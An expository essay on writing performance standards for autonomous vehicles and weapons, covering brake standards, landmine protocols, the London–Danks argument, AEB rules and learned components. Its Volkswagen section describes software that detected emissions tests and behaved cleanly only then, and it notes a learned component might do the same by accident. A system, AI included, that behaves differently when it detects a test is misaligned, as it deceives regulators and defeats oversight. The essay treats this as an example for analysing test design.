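# Performance standards for autonomous systems: function, tolerance and context

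## What a performance standard specifies

A performance standard is a rule that sets a result a product must achieve and how to test for it, but leaves the design to the maker. Regulators write such rules for brakes, child seats and many other products. Each standard specifies a function, a tolerance and a context. The function is what the product must do. The tolerance is how far, or how often, the product may fall short and still pass. The context is the set of conditions in which the product must perform its function within that tolerance.

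Self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons make function, tolerance and context harder to specify, because these machines assess their own situation and select behaviour to suit it. The philosophers David Danks and Alex John London have questioned whether anyone can write a performance standard for such a machine at all. Examining a standard that works makes their doubt easier to assess.

### The brake standard for American cars

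In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135 (FMVSS 135) governs the brakes of passenger cars, and of trucks and buses with a rated loaded weight of up to 3,500 kg. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued it in 1995. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, under the title *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*.

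The central test is called "cold effectiveness". A test driver brings the car to 100 km/h, shifts to neutral and stops in the shortest distance possible. The function is to stop the car. The tolerance is 70 metres, measured from where the driver applies force to the pedal to where the car stands still. The driver makes six stops, and at least one must be within 70 metres. On every stop, the car must also stay inside a lane 3.5 metres wide and swing no more than 15 degrees off its line, and no wheel may lock for longer than a tenth of a second while the car is moving faster than 15 km/h.

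The context takes up far more of the text. The pavement must have a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, so a reference tyre can push along the road with slightly more force than the weight it carries. The slope in the direction of travel may not exceed 1%, the wind may not exceed 5 metres per second, and the air temperature must be between 0 and 40 °C. The tester runs the whole series twice, once with the car at its maximum rated weight and once with only 180 kg on board, including the driver and instruments. The brakes must be at 65 to 100 °C before each stop, and the driver must press the pedal with a force of 65 to 500 newtons, where 500 newtons is roughly the weight of a 50 kg mass. (The online text prints both figures of each pair as upper limits. This looks like a misprint for a range, since another clause mentions a "lower limit" for temperature.) Before the measurements, the driver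 beds the brakes in with 200 stops from 80 km/h.

Where the standard gives a range of conditions, the car must pass at every point within it. A car that stops in 68 metres on a cool day but never in less than 73 on a hot one fails. The car does not have to pass on every stop, however, so one that stopped once in 69 metres and five times in 75 would pass. The 70-metre limit therefore measures what the brakes can do, but gives little indication of how consistently they do it. Presumably the standard allows this because the driver's foot accounts for some of the variation between stops.

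For vehicles too slow to reach 100 km/h, a formula replaces the fixed distance:

$$S \le 0.10V + 0.0060V^2$$

Here *S* is the stopping distance in metres and *V* is the test speed in km/h. At 100 km/h the two terms are 10 and 60 metres, which add up to the familiar 70 metres. The first term equals the distance a car covers in 0.36 seconds at its starting speed, so in effect it allows time for the brakes to take hold. The second corresponds to a steady deceleration of about 6.4 metres per second squared, or about two thirds of the acceleration due to gravity.

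The limit then loosens as the car's condition gets worse.

| Condition of the car | Longest permitted stop from 100 km/h | Stops in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cold brakes, everything working | 70 m | 6 |
| Engine off | 70 m | 6 |
| Fault in the antilock system | 85 m | 6 |
| Brakes hot from 15 hard slowdowns | 89 m | 2 |
| Fault in the valve that balances front and rear brakes | 110 m | 6 |
| Power assistance lost | 168 m | 6 |
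| One hydraulic circuit broken | 168 m | 4, or 10 in a row if the brakes have no independent second circuit |

Each row is in the table because someone could name the condition in advance and tell a technician how to produce it, for example by pulling out a connector or opening a brake line. The table leaves out some conditions, such as wet and icy roads, for which FMVSS 135 sets no stopping distance. Cars without antilock brakes are tested on more slippery surfaces, but that test determines which wheels lock first, and stopping distance does not affect the result.

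### A tolerance stated as a rate

Seventy metres is a distance, but other standards express the tolerance as a frequency. The law on landmines has a short example. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) explains in *CCW Amended Protocol II* that the Protocol regulates mines without banning them; the ban on anti-personnel mines came later, in the Ottawa Convention.

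The limits cover anti-personnel mines that aircraft drop or artillery scatters from a distance. Under the Protocol's Technical Annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days after emplacement. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, in which a component such as a battery runs down permanently. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine 120 days after emplacement. If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may still be intact after 30 days, and up to ten may still be able to kill after 120 days. If all 1,000 were still intact on day 120, self-deactivation would have to have disarmed at least 990 of them.

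The function in this case is to stop being dangerous on time, and the tolerance is precise, but the Technical Annex specifies little of the context. It gives no soil type, temperature, number of mines to test or test method, so two governments could test the same mine under different conditions and reach different verdicts. Showing a failure rate of one in 1,000 also takes many more trials than the six stops that can show a car is able to stop in 70 metres.

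### Performance, design and management

A design standard prescribes how to build a product. FMVSS 135 contains several such clauses among its performance requirements. The service brakes must be operated by a foot control, the parking brake must be a friction brake, and the letters of the brake-fluid warning must be at least 3.2 mm high.

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the foot-control clause for vehicles that only an automated driving system (the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving) can drive, because no human will need the pedal (*Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*). The proposal would keep the stopping distances, which its abstract ties to the "primary safety purpose" of the standard. According to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for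 Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it would also remove the friction-type clause but keep the result that clause was meant to achieve, which is that the parking brake must hold the car for five minutes on a 20% slope, facing either way. NHTSA (2026) extended the public comment period to 26 August.

The proposal supports the case for performance standards, since its stopping distances remain usable while the design clauses have become outdated. It also shows that the two kinds of rule are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. The context of the 70-metre test included pedal force, which cannot apply to a car without a pedal. NHTSA would instead start the measurement when the driving system transmits its electronic braking command, and would let each maker specify the command that the tester should use. Writing in Automotive Testing Technology International in August 2026, the compliance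 specialist Ganesh Shete pointed out that the industry has not agreed on an electronic equivalent of a panic stop. He also noted that an automated controller can raise the pressure to compensate when hot brakes fade, and that the proposal does not settle whether the tester should leave that compensation on or switch it off to measure the hardware alone. Even for brakes, someone has to decide what counts as part of the product before anyone can measure its performance.

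A management-based rule prescribes how the maker or operator must handle risk, through inspections, records and procedures, and fixes neither the design nor the final result. For example, a pipeline safety provision printed in the Federal Register, the US government's gazette, in December 2005 requires operators to set five-year intervals, never longer than 68 months, for assessing the integrity of their own pipes. An inspector can check whether the assessments took place, which gives some evidence of how the company works but only indirect evidence of whether the pipe will leak. The next entry, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2005), instead proposes a performance rule to improve the stopping distances of truck tractors.

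American federal policy favours performance standards over prescriptive ones. The Department of Defense's *Performance Specification Guide SD-15* quotes the governing circular, under which agencies should "give preference to performance standards when such standards may reasonably be used". Trade is one reason, since a design rule can easily shut out a foreign product that does the same job by other means. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues the circular, lists performance criteria alongside the duty to treat imported products no less favourably than domestic ones. Performance standards also let makers look for cheaper or better designs without asking permission, and let the regulator test whether a brake stops the car without understanding how the brake works. A measured stopping distance is also hard to dispute, which matters in the United States because the law requires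 vehicle standards to be objective.

These advantages depend on a measurable result and a test that approximates real use reasonably well. If either is missing, a regulator has little choice but to prescribe the design or supervise the maker.

### Who keeps the product in its context

A car that stops in 70 metres on a good surface may need far more on ice, and its brakes don't prevent anyone from driving onto ice. The test result is a reliable guide to performance on the road only if a person or system keeps the product within conditions like those of the test, or makes allowance when it leaves them.

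*Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018) describes two ways in which the context of a part can be settled in an ordinary car. In one, the surrounding machinery settles it. The conditions in which an engine module operates, for example, depend mostly on the vehicle's other components. The carmaker controls those components too, so it can work out in advance what conditions the module will face.

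In other cases, a person checks that the conditions are suitable. Traditional cruise control holds a fixed speed whether the motorway is clear or jammed, so the driver has to keep judging whether the road and traffic suit a fixed speed. Newer systems adjust the speed themselves, but the driver still decides when to switch them on and then supervises them. A standard for cruise control can therefore concentrate on how well the device holds its speed, because the driver decides when holding a speed is sensible.

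People can also control the context of use with physical barriers, such as fences. Under the United Nations protocol, an army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand may use mines that miss the 30-day and 120-day limits if it marks the area, keeps civilians out with a fence or other means, has soldiers monitor it, and either clears the mines before leaving or hands the area to another state that accepts the same duties. Regulation of machines follows this pattern throughout, with less strict requirements on the product when people control the conditions of use more reliably.

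The driver controls the conditions in which a car is used, and the state tests drivers very differently from cars. London and Danks describe a driving licence as resting on knowledge of the rules of the road, recognition of contexts and other decision-making, of which the examiner sees only a small sample on a simple course. The state assumes that a person who manages the sample will manage arbitrary situations in real traffic, so no examiner checks a learner at every point in a range of temperatures and slopes. Someone who passed in a quiet suburb in June may drive through a city in a January storm, because the state trusts ordinary human judgement to cover the difference. That trust is reasonable because examiners already know a good deal about people. For example, they can assume without checking that a learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat.

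### Automation, autonomy and learned components

Automation means that a machine carries out a function without a person acting at the time, in a context that something or someone else has set. For example, the antilock brakes in FMVSS 135 sense how fast the wheels are turning and adjust the braking force to control slip, without the driver's help. But they work only during braking, which the driver usually starts in a conventional car.

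Autonomy goes further, though definitions vary. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines it as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. The taxonomy distinguishes autonomy from automation and artificial intelligence, but its definition, read literally, would cover a thermostat. London and Danks use a narrower definition, in which an autonomous vehicle takes over identifying its context and then selects behaviour to suit it. Their definition is more useful for a standard because it specifies exactly what passes from the person to the machine. Under it, cruise control is not autonomous as long as the driver decides when the road is suitable for it, however well it adjusts the vehicle's speed.

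Many autonomous systems contain learned components, which are pieces of software that engineers fit to examples instead of writing as rules. To build one that recognises pedestrians, engineers run a program on a large collection of labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Learning is separate from autonomy, since a machine that follows handwritten rules can be autonomous, and a product under constant human supervision can contain a learned component.

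It matters a great deal whether a system keeps learning after it is tested. Engineers can freeze a learned component before it goes into use, so that the tested software stays the same until the maker issues a new version. Other systems go on learning in use. NASA lists this as a separate capability, which it describes as adapting to changing conditions without explicit reprogramming, based on past experience or the experience of other systems. A test of such a system describes only the version that existed on the day of the test.

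A performance standard can still work for a system that changes in use. Brake linings wear down, and FMVSS 135 deals with this through 200 bedding-in stops and a requirement that the brakes adjust automatically for wear. This works because wear is slow and its direction is known. A system that learns changes according to what it encounters, which its maker cannot know beforehand. NASA lists, among the engineering challenges of autonomy, working out how a system will behave when its surroundings are largely unknown, when it can adapt to them during operations, or both. Freezing the software removes only the difficulty of adaptation. A frozen driving system can still encounter a street unlike any in its tests, and there may be no driver on board to notice.

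## The argument that autonomous systems cannot be given such a standard

In 2016 the US Department of Transportation suggested regulating automated vehicles with the same kind of rules as brakes. Researchers would develop new performance metrics, set a minimum or maximum for each, design the test procedures and add the results to the federal safety standards. Danks and London objected in a short article, "Regulating Autonomous Systems: Beyond Standards" (2017), and returned to the objection in their 2018 paper. In *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue*, Rea (2017) reports London's view that the state regulates a car's machinery and licenses its driver but has no comparable way to judge how a car drives itself.

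As the 2018 paper presents it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A performance standard sets a tolerance for a function within a given context.
2. Something outside the product secures that context, either the surrounding machinery or a person.
3. An autonomous system identifies its context itself and selects its behaviour to suit.
4. People want autonomous systems for situations in which nobody can specify the context beforehand, and in which there may be no person present to identify it.
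5. So nobody can supply the given context, and a precondition for writing a performance standard is missing.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can specify the contexts beforehand. A driverless shuttle that runs between two car parks behind a fence might have to tell apart four situations: a clear path, an obstacle, a passenger boarding and a low battery. It identifies its context without human help, yet a tester could stage all four situations and measure what the shuttle does in each. When a machine identifies its own context, the tester has one more thing to test, but the test becomes doubtful only if the situations have no known limit. London and Danks allow for cases like the shuttle. They say that autonomous systems are meant for unspecified contexts "almost by definition", and they limit their conclusion to vehicles that operate outside clear, well-defined contexts.

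The word "context" also has different meanings in the premises. In the brake standard, it means the range of conditions in which the car must pass. When a driving system identifies its context, the word means the particular situation the system is in, such as a school crossing or a lane closure. A regulator could fix the range of conditions, say one city in daylight, without listing every situation that might arise there. The argument needs a further reason why fixing the range would not be enough.

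### Seven sources of uncertainty

London and Danks look for that reason in seven questions about how a vehicle identifies its context and acts on it. Their paper illustrates only the third, briefly mentioning changes such as different pedestrian behaviour or traffic density. However, there are examples of all seven in ordinary traffic.

1. Is the set of contexts closed or open-ended? A shuttle on a private loop may meet a few dozen kinds of situation. A city taxi may meet a street parade, a burst water main or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and next week something that nobody thought of.
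2. Does each context have features that identify it, and how reliable are they? A sign and a group of children usually indicate a school crossing, but a tree may hide the sign, and the children may be inside.
3. How easily do those features change within the same environment? People standing at a kerb usually want to cross. If the city moves a bus stop to that corner, most of them will be waiting for a bus.
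4. Do the features depend on the environment? In the United States a yellow line separates opposing traffic. In Germany the permanent lines are white, and yellow ones mark a temporary layout at roadworks.
5. Can the sensors detect the features in all conditions? Low sun can blind a camera to the colour of a traffic light, and snow can cover the lane markings.
6. When the vehicle has the right context and function, how reliably does it conform to the relevant norms? The robotics researcher Missy Cummings, whom Duke Today (2018) quotes, observed that human drivers will cross a double yellow line to give a cyclist room, whereas a rules-based car would stay in its lane.
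7. If the vehicle misidentifies its context, how quickly and safely can it recover? Suppose a car takes a queue at a traffic light for a row of parked cars and pulls out to pass. It has to notice the mistake and get back into its lane before anything comes the other way.

London and Danks don't regard these questions as insurmountable, but they hold that a traditional performance standard presupposes a positive answer to all of them. Some of the questions are harder than others. A tester can check a sensor by placing a dummy pedestrian in artificial rain, and can check recovery by starting the car in the wrong manoeuvre and timing the correction. Both tests would resemble a brake test. Open-ended contexts and unfamiliar environments are harder to test, because testers can't stage a situation that nobody has thought of.

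The brake standard does not meet the condition that London and Danks describe. People brake in an open-ended set of conditions, and FMVSS 135 sets no stopping distance for wet or icy roads. NHTSA could still write the standard because a driver deals with the conditions that the test leaves out. Regulators can therefore write a performance standard for a system used in an open-ended set of contexts, but without a driver to handle the untested conditions, people can't rely on a pass. A critic of this version of the argument has to show that passing the test would justify trust, not just that someone could design a test. London and Danks move towards this version when they conclude that current vehicle regulation cannot provide "credible social assurance" of safety.

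### Missing standards and impossible ones

London and Danks claim that no performance standards exist for judging how well a vehicle identifies its contexts. They also make the stronger claim, citing their 2017 article, that "it is not even clear that such standards are possible".

Safety engineers at the time largely accepted the weak claim. Menon and Alexander wrote that no applicable standards fully addressed the safety of autonomous vehicles, and warned that the race to be first to market could encourage "quick and dirty" development. The claim is no longer literally true. In 2020 the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. It sets a requirement on context identification that a car can pass or fail: the system must recognise when it is about to leave its permitted conditions and hand control back in time. But the regulation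 at first covered only slow motorway traffic, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, and it keeps a driver in the seat as a fallback.

Much of the weak claim still holds for vehicles without a driver. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that the terminology of industry safety standards still reflects assumptions made for vehicles under human supervision. They point out that a driverless vehicle has to cope with an open world, enforce its own operating limits, fit in with other road users and satisfy legal and ethical constraints. The UN regulation of June 2026 covers driverless vehicles, but it relies on audits and safety arguments as well as tests.

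The strong claim is less clear, because London and Danks state it in two ways. They say it is unclear whether such standards are possible, but also that a "necessary precondition" for specifying one is missing, which would mean that none can be specified. The lane-keeping regulation counts against the second, unqualified version, because its drafters supplied the missing precondition by narrowing the context until they could define it.

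London and Danks propose approving vehicles in stages, on the model of drug regulation, and this proposal also counts against the unqualified version of the argument. Their regulator would begin with benchmarks such as a number of driving hours in various contexts without human intervention, or a tolerable accident rate, and would approve a vehicle only for the contexts in which it met them. Each benchmark has a function, a tolerance and a context, so it is a performance standard by any ordinary definition. London and Danks reject the narrower idea that a single pass-or-fail test, in conditions fixed beforehand, is enough to show that a vehicle is safe wherever it goes, which is much easier to defend than the claim that no standard is possible.

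### Context identification as one more function

An engineer might answer that context identification is simply another function, so the regulator should give it a tolerance and test it like the rest. Suppose a car misidentifies a share *e* of the situations it meets and corrects a share *r* of those mistakes in time. When it identifies the situation correctly, it still behaves wrongly in a share *b* of cases. If every uncorrected mistake leads to a failure, the overall failure rate *p* is:

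$$p = e(1-r) + (1-e)b$$

A hypothetical car misidentifies one situation in 1,000 and corrects 95% of those mistakes. It also behaves wrongly in one of every 100,000 situations that it identifies correctly. It therefore fails in about six situations out of 100,000, and five of those six failures begin with a misidentified context. Setting a tolerance for context identification would improve this car's safety far more than a stricter test of its driving would.

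However, each of these numbers depends on where and when it is measured. The car will probably misread more situations in snow than in sunshine. The test of context identification therefore needs its own context, such as dry roads in daylight, and something has to keep the car within that context. If the car does this itself, it must again identify a context, and that ability needs its own tolerance and test context. This looks like a regress, in which each standard depends on a further one.

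The regress stops once something other than the car ensures that the outermost context holds, or once that context is so easy to recognise that mistakes hardly matter. A city meets both conditions reasonably well. The operator chooses where its fleet operates, and satellite positioning makes a car in Phoenix unlikely to behave as if it were in Boston. A regulator could then set a maximum number of failures per million kilometres in that city. Nobody would have to list the situations, because testers could use whatever situations arose on the streets.

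Specifying the context only coarsely makes it easier to keep the car inside it, but harder to know how the car will behave there. A narrow context such as "dry road, no roadworks, no pedestrian within 50 metres" needs few tests, but a car may leave it within a minute and must detect that it has. A car is much less likely to leave a whole city without detecting it, but a city contains far more situations than any test can sample. A flooded underpass, for example, may not occur during the test year, and the city may have changed by the year after.

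Weather complicates the city example, since an operator in a city further north than Phoenix cannot prevent snow. If the approval covers only dry roads, either the operator must recall its cars in time or the cars must detect the change themselves. Koopman and Widen describe this duty to enforce operating limits. Guidance from the University of York on the safety of autonomous systems also calls for evidence about the outer context. In its first stage, developers define and validate a model of the operating domain, and then the scenarios within it, before they look for hazards. The need for validation implies that a developer's description of the domain can be wrong.

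London and Danks would probably accept much of this. They grant that the full range of contexts may be easier to discover for a delivery truck that runs only between a freight terminal and a few depots on controlled roads. Even this truck will meet road closures and detours, so either it must be able to take arbitrary routes or its permitted use must be narrowed. For a truck that delivers to any address in a city, they say, confidence depends more on whether the developers' assumptions about the city are adequate. The regress therefore ends in an assumption about the world that the test cannot confirm.

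### Drivers get licences without a list of contexts

Human drivers also face an open-ended set of contexts, yet they can get a driving licence without anyone listing those contexts. A missing list therefore does not rule out approval.

The comparison is sound, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a driving test is not a performance standard in the sense that the brake test is. Licensing does show that a state can reasonably approve a driver without such a standard, provided it has grounds to trust the candidate beyond the short drive the examiner sees. London and Danks answer that no regulatory system can yet assess whether a vehicle can do a driver's job in vague or unknown contexts while conforming to the relevant norms.

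Engineers have given reasons to doubt that a machine deserves the same trust. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of a drive from York to London. The goal leaves almost everything open, and a human driver will "fill in" the details on the way. Developers of an autonomous system transfer those decisions to a machine that lacks a person's understanding of context. A learner driver who has never seen a fallen tree across a road still knows roughly what to do about one, so an examiner can take that for granted but would need evidence that an autonomous car could handle it.

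Experience might supply the evidence. Driverless taxis have carried passengers in several American cities for years, which they had not done when London and Danks were writing. Cars in a fleet also tend to run the same software, so the behaviour of one is good evidence about the others. But a flaw in that software can affect the whole fleet, not just one car as with a human driver. London and Danks call a record such as two million miles without an accident relatively uninformative, because it omits the contexts in which the car drove those miles. An operator can answer this objection by publishing where and when its cars drove, but the record then supports trust only in similar conditions.

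Human supervision has weaknesses too. Scientific American's *To Make Autonomous Vehicles Safe, We Have to Rethink "Autonomous" and "Safe"* suggests that partially autonomous cars shouldn't have to pass a full driving test, which makes sense if a licensed person does the rest. It also notes that drivers overestimate these cars, and that some rely on systems that need constant supervision to dodge obstacles, or even to drive them while they are drunk. The person who is supposed to keep the product in its context may therefore not be doing so, in which case a standard that assumes an attentive driver gives less protection than it appears to.

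### Leaving it to each industry's rules

In *The Future of Legal and Ethical Regulations for Autonomous Robotics* (2018), the aerospace engineer Huan Xu and the lawyer Joseph Borson argue that autonomy is an outgrowth of existing systems and needs no regulatory theory of its own. They point out that a traffic light that changes when it senses a waiting car is already autonomous in some sense, as is a medical device that releases a drug in response to readings from the body. Regulators dealt with such machines for years without a general law of autonomy, and Xu and Borson expect attempts at a unified theory to fail.

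Borson and Xu later put the point more moderately. In *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), they accept that autonomous components need some special rules, but call autonomy an "inadequate lens" for the whole subject. They expect regulation to be path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices make it hard to change course even when a better option is available. They therefore expect self-driving cars to be regulated like cars, and diagnostic software like medical devices.

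Their comparison of industries gives the prediction some support. American aviation rules kept a remote pilot in command of every drone, because the existing system was designed around a pilot. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed requiring a drone that loses its communications link to carry out a predetermined action automatically. California instead required makers of autonomous cars to describe how the vehicle reacts outside its operating conditions, for instance by returning control to the driver or moving out of the traffic lanes. Both rules concern safe behaviour when something goes wrong, but the aviation proposal prescribes a result, while California's rule requires disclosure. Designers of drones and cars need to know this difference, and they could not have learned it from a general theory of autonomy.

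The position has held up well as a forecast. NHTSA's 2026 brake proposal adapts the existing standard to cars without pedals and keeps its stopping distances, much as Borson and Xu would have predicted. But the proposal covers only how well the brakes work when the driving system applies them, not whether the system applies them when it should. London and Danks complained about this kind of omission. They were asking what regulation ought to achieve, independently of legal tradition, while Borson and Xu were mostly predicting what regulators will do. Both can be right, in which case regulators will keep adapting rules that don't address the main risk.

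Borson and Xu concede much of this, writing that existing frameworks work less well for technology that has no close precedent. Regulators may then impose rules that don't fit, they write, such as requiring an operator for a machine that would work better without one. London and Danks's argument also doesn't apply to Borson and Xu's traffic light, which distinguishes a handful of situations that its engineers chose in advance, so a technician can test all of them.

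The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Borson and Xu describe how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinical data for high-risk medical devices and can demand surveillance after approval. London and Danks object specifically to the rules for vehicles, and they propose a similar system for cars, borrowed from another industry's existing rules. Borson and Xu's work gives a reason to doubt that car regulators will adopt it, and London and Danks also expect strong political resistance.

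### Autonomy, sensitivity to context, or learning

Autonomous vehicles act without a driver, behave differently in different contexts, and usually contain learned components. Each of these properties could undermine a performance standard. Products that have only some of them are useful comparisons.

Learning on its own does not rule out a performance standard. The FDA has approved IDx-DR, which uses a learned component to detect diabetic eye disease in images of the eye. According to Borson and Xu, the agency required the maker to verify and validate the software and to show through performance testing that it works. Clinic staff choose the patient and take the picture, so the software receives a known kind of input for a known purpose. In their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Heather Roff and Danks also distinguish "learning-autonomy" from "planning-autonomy".

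Learning does make it harder to draw conclusions about untested cases. The TAS Functionality Node's *Regulation*, a research group's account of work led by John Downer, observes that engineers can verify a robot with conventional parts and explicit code in ways they can't verify one with learned components, even if both do the same job. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* gives two reasons: the specification developers actually use differs from what people want the system to do, and the resulting model is opaque. An engineer who has tested a car at 30 and 50 km/h can read handwritten software to see whether anything odd happens at 40, but may have to rely mostly on more tests if the component is learned.

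Sensitivity to context can defeat a test without any learning, as it did with Volkswagen's diesel cars. In the official emissions test at the time, a technician drove the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found in September 2015 that Volkswagen's software could detect this test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but reduced their effect on the road.

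In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The EPA said emissions were up to 40 times the limit of 0.07 grams per mile, or up to 2.8 grams per mile. About 480,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million were affected worldwide.

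A person drove these cars, and engineers wrote the software by hand. The software identified a context and selected a behaviour, so a very literal reading of London and Danks's definition would cover it. But it distinguished only two contexts, which its designers had chosen in advance, and nobody would call the cars autonomous. Even so, the laboratory result revealed almost nothing about how the cars behaved on the road. Once a product can distinguish a test from ordinary use, the tester needs a separate reason to believe that it behaves the same way in both.

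Volkswagen's engineers created the mismatch deliberately, but a learned component could produce a similar one by accident, for example by relying on a feature of test-track dummies that real pedestrians lack. An investigator would find no line of code specifying this behavior, because nobody would have written one. Such a mismatch is more dangerous in an autonomous car, since there may be no driver to notice that the car is behaving differently than it did in the test.

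Regulators responded to the diesel scandal by changing the context of the test. Within days, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, which it did not specify. The European Union was already preparing on-road tests and now set binding limits for them. A tester drives the car through town, countryside and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes with a portable analyser attached. From September 2017, new diesel models could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. From January 2020, the on-road limit for new models fell to 1.43 times the laboratory limit, or about 114 milligrams.

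The new test is still a performance standard. It covers a much wider context than the old one, with a looser tolerance in exchange, and nobody had to list every road on which a car might be driven. This is good evidence against the claim that a standard is impossible unless its contexts are listed. The remedy worked partly because a milligram of nitrogen oxides counts the same on every road, so a tester can judge the analyser's reading without knowing what situation the car is in. Judging driving does require knowing the situation. Crossing a double yellow line is a fault on an empty road but may be the right thing to do beside a cyclist, so a tester who records that the car crossed the line must decide what it should have done there before marking a pass or a fail.

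## Stating the function of a system that chooses its own behaviour

A brake's function can be stated as "stop the car" because the driver decides when the car should stop. An automated driving system takes over that decision along with the rest of driving, so its function could be summarised as "drive safely". Testers can't test that as it stands, because they have to know beforehand which observations would count as a failure.

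Counting collisions is not enough to judge whether a car drives safely. A driving system has done nothing wrong if another driver runs into it at a red light, and a car that overtakes on a blind bend has driven badly even if nothing was coming the other way. A car that stayed parked would also get a perfect score. Passengers want to get somewhere, so safe driving involves a compromise between caution and progress, which the word "safely" does not specify. A regulator who wants a pass or a fail must replace the word with statements about distances, speeds and rights of way, and each replacement may leave out something that people took for granted.

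### Examples in place of a requirement

Engineers who write safety software by hand normally start from a written requirement, and a tester can check the software against it. For a learned component, examples define much of the intended behaviour instead.

In symbols, training on *n* labelled images searches for a function *h* whose answer for each image *x* comes as close as possible to its label *u*:

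$$h(x_i) \approx u_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

The engineers want *h* to match a target function *f*, which would give the right answer for every image the camera could produce. Nobody has written *f* down, and people know its value only for labelled images. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other companies, defines one part of a learned component's error as the distance between *f* and the closest function that the chosen type of model can represent. It marks *f* as unknown, so engineers can estimate the error only by labelling more examples.

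Omissions are harder to find when a collection of training images, rather than a written requirement, defines what the software must recognise. A reviewer who reads that the software must recognise people who are walking, standing or running can ask about people in wheelchairs. A collection of a million images may contain no wheelchairs without anyone having decided to leave them out, and a reviewer will notice only by thinking of wheelchairs and then searching for them. Engineers often test the component on images set aside from the same collection, so the test omits wheelchairs too and the component can still get an excellent score.

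*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a possible mismatch between the designers' objectives and what the model learned. It also cites an earlier analysis of ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for faults in electronics, which found that about 40% of the standard's software safety methods don't apply to learned components. One remedy it mentions is to break a learned component into smaller ones with narrower tasks. Correct behaviour is easier to define for "report the colour of the traffic light" than for "understand the junction". But someone then has to specify how the pieces work together, which brings back some of the original difficulty.

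### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. Their intentions are implicit and often ambiguous, but engineers need an explicit, concrete specification to build from. The paper attributes the gap to three causes: the environment is too complex and changeable to describe in full, the system itself is complex and unpredictable, and people transfer decisions to the system.

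Their medical example shows how a gap can arise even in a narrow task. The AI Clinician is an experimental program that advises on intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommends how much fluid to give and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors intend to cure the patient, but a computer cannot calculate a cure directly. The developers therefore used 48 variables to sort patients into 750 states, and had the program favour treatments likely to move a patient towards a higher-scoring state. It ignores the patient's history and has only the data that staff have entered in the electronic record, which omits some losses of fluid. Burton and colleagues warn that the program may therefore suggest more fluid when a doctor could tell that the patient already has too much. The program would then be giving bad advice while following its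 specification correctly.

Burton and colleagues argue that learning only moves the problem of the gap in driving, even though it lets engineers use examples of behaviour that they can't put into rules. They describe software that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. Engineers who use such a component still have to demonstrate that its behaviour matches the intention, so they need some statement of that intention.

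The same authors conclude that no one can completely specify the environment for city driving. As the brake standard shows, a performance standard may not need such a specification. A regulator does need a function that is specific enough to test and broad enough for a pass to be meaningful. Rule-makers have tried functions ranging from a single emergency manoeuvre to everything a good driver does.

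### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted or has not braked hard enough. NHTSA adopted a standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, in May 2024 and amended the standard that November. Many carmakers use learned components to find pedestrians and vehicles in camera images, but the standard applies in the same way whatever software the system uses.

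NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires automatic emergency braking to operate at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h when the danger is a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h when it is a pedestrian. In track tests at speeds of up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the dummy vehicle or the mannequin. The pedestrian tests take place in daylight (at least 2,000 lux) and in darkness (at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon).

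The pass condition for AEB is stricter than the one for brakes, where one good stop out of six is enough. Carmakers asked NHTSA for a similar allowance, such as passing on five runs out of seven, and for contact at up to 10 km/h to be excused. NHTSA refused both because it considered the two tests too different to compare. There is good reason to agree, because in most AEB tests nobody presses the pedal, so the variation between runs comes from the product.

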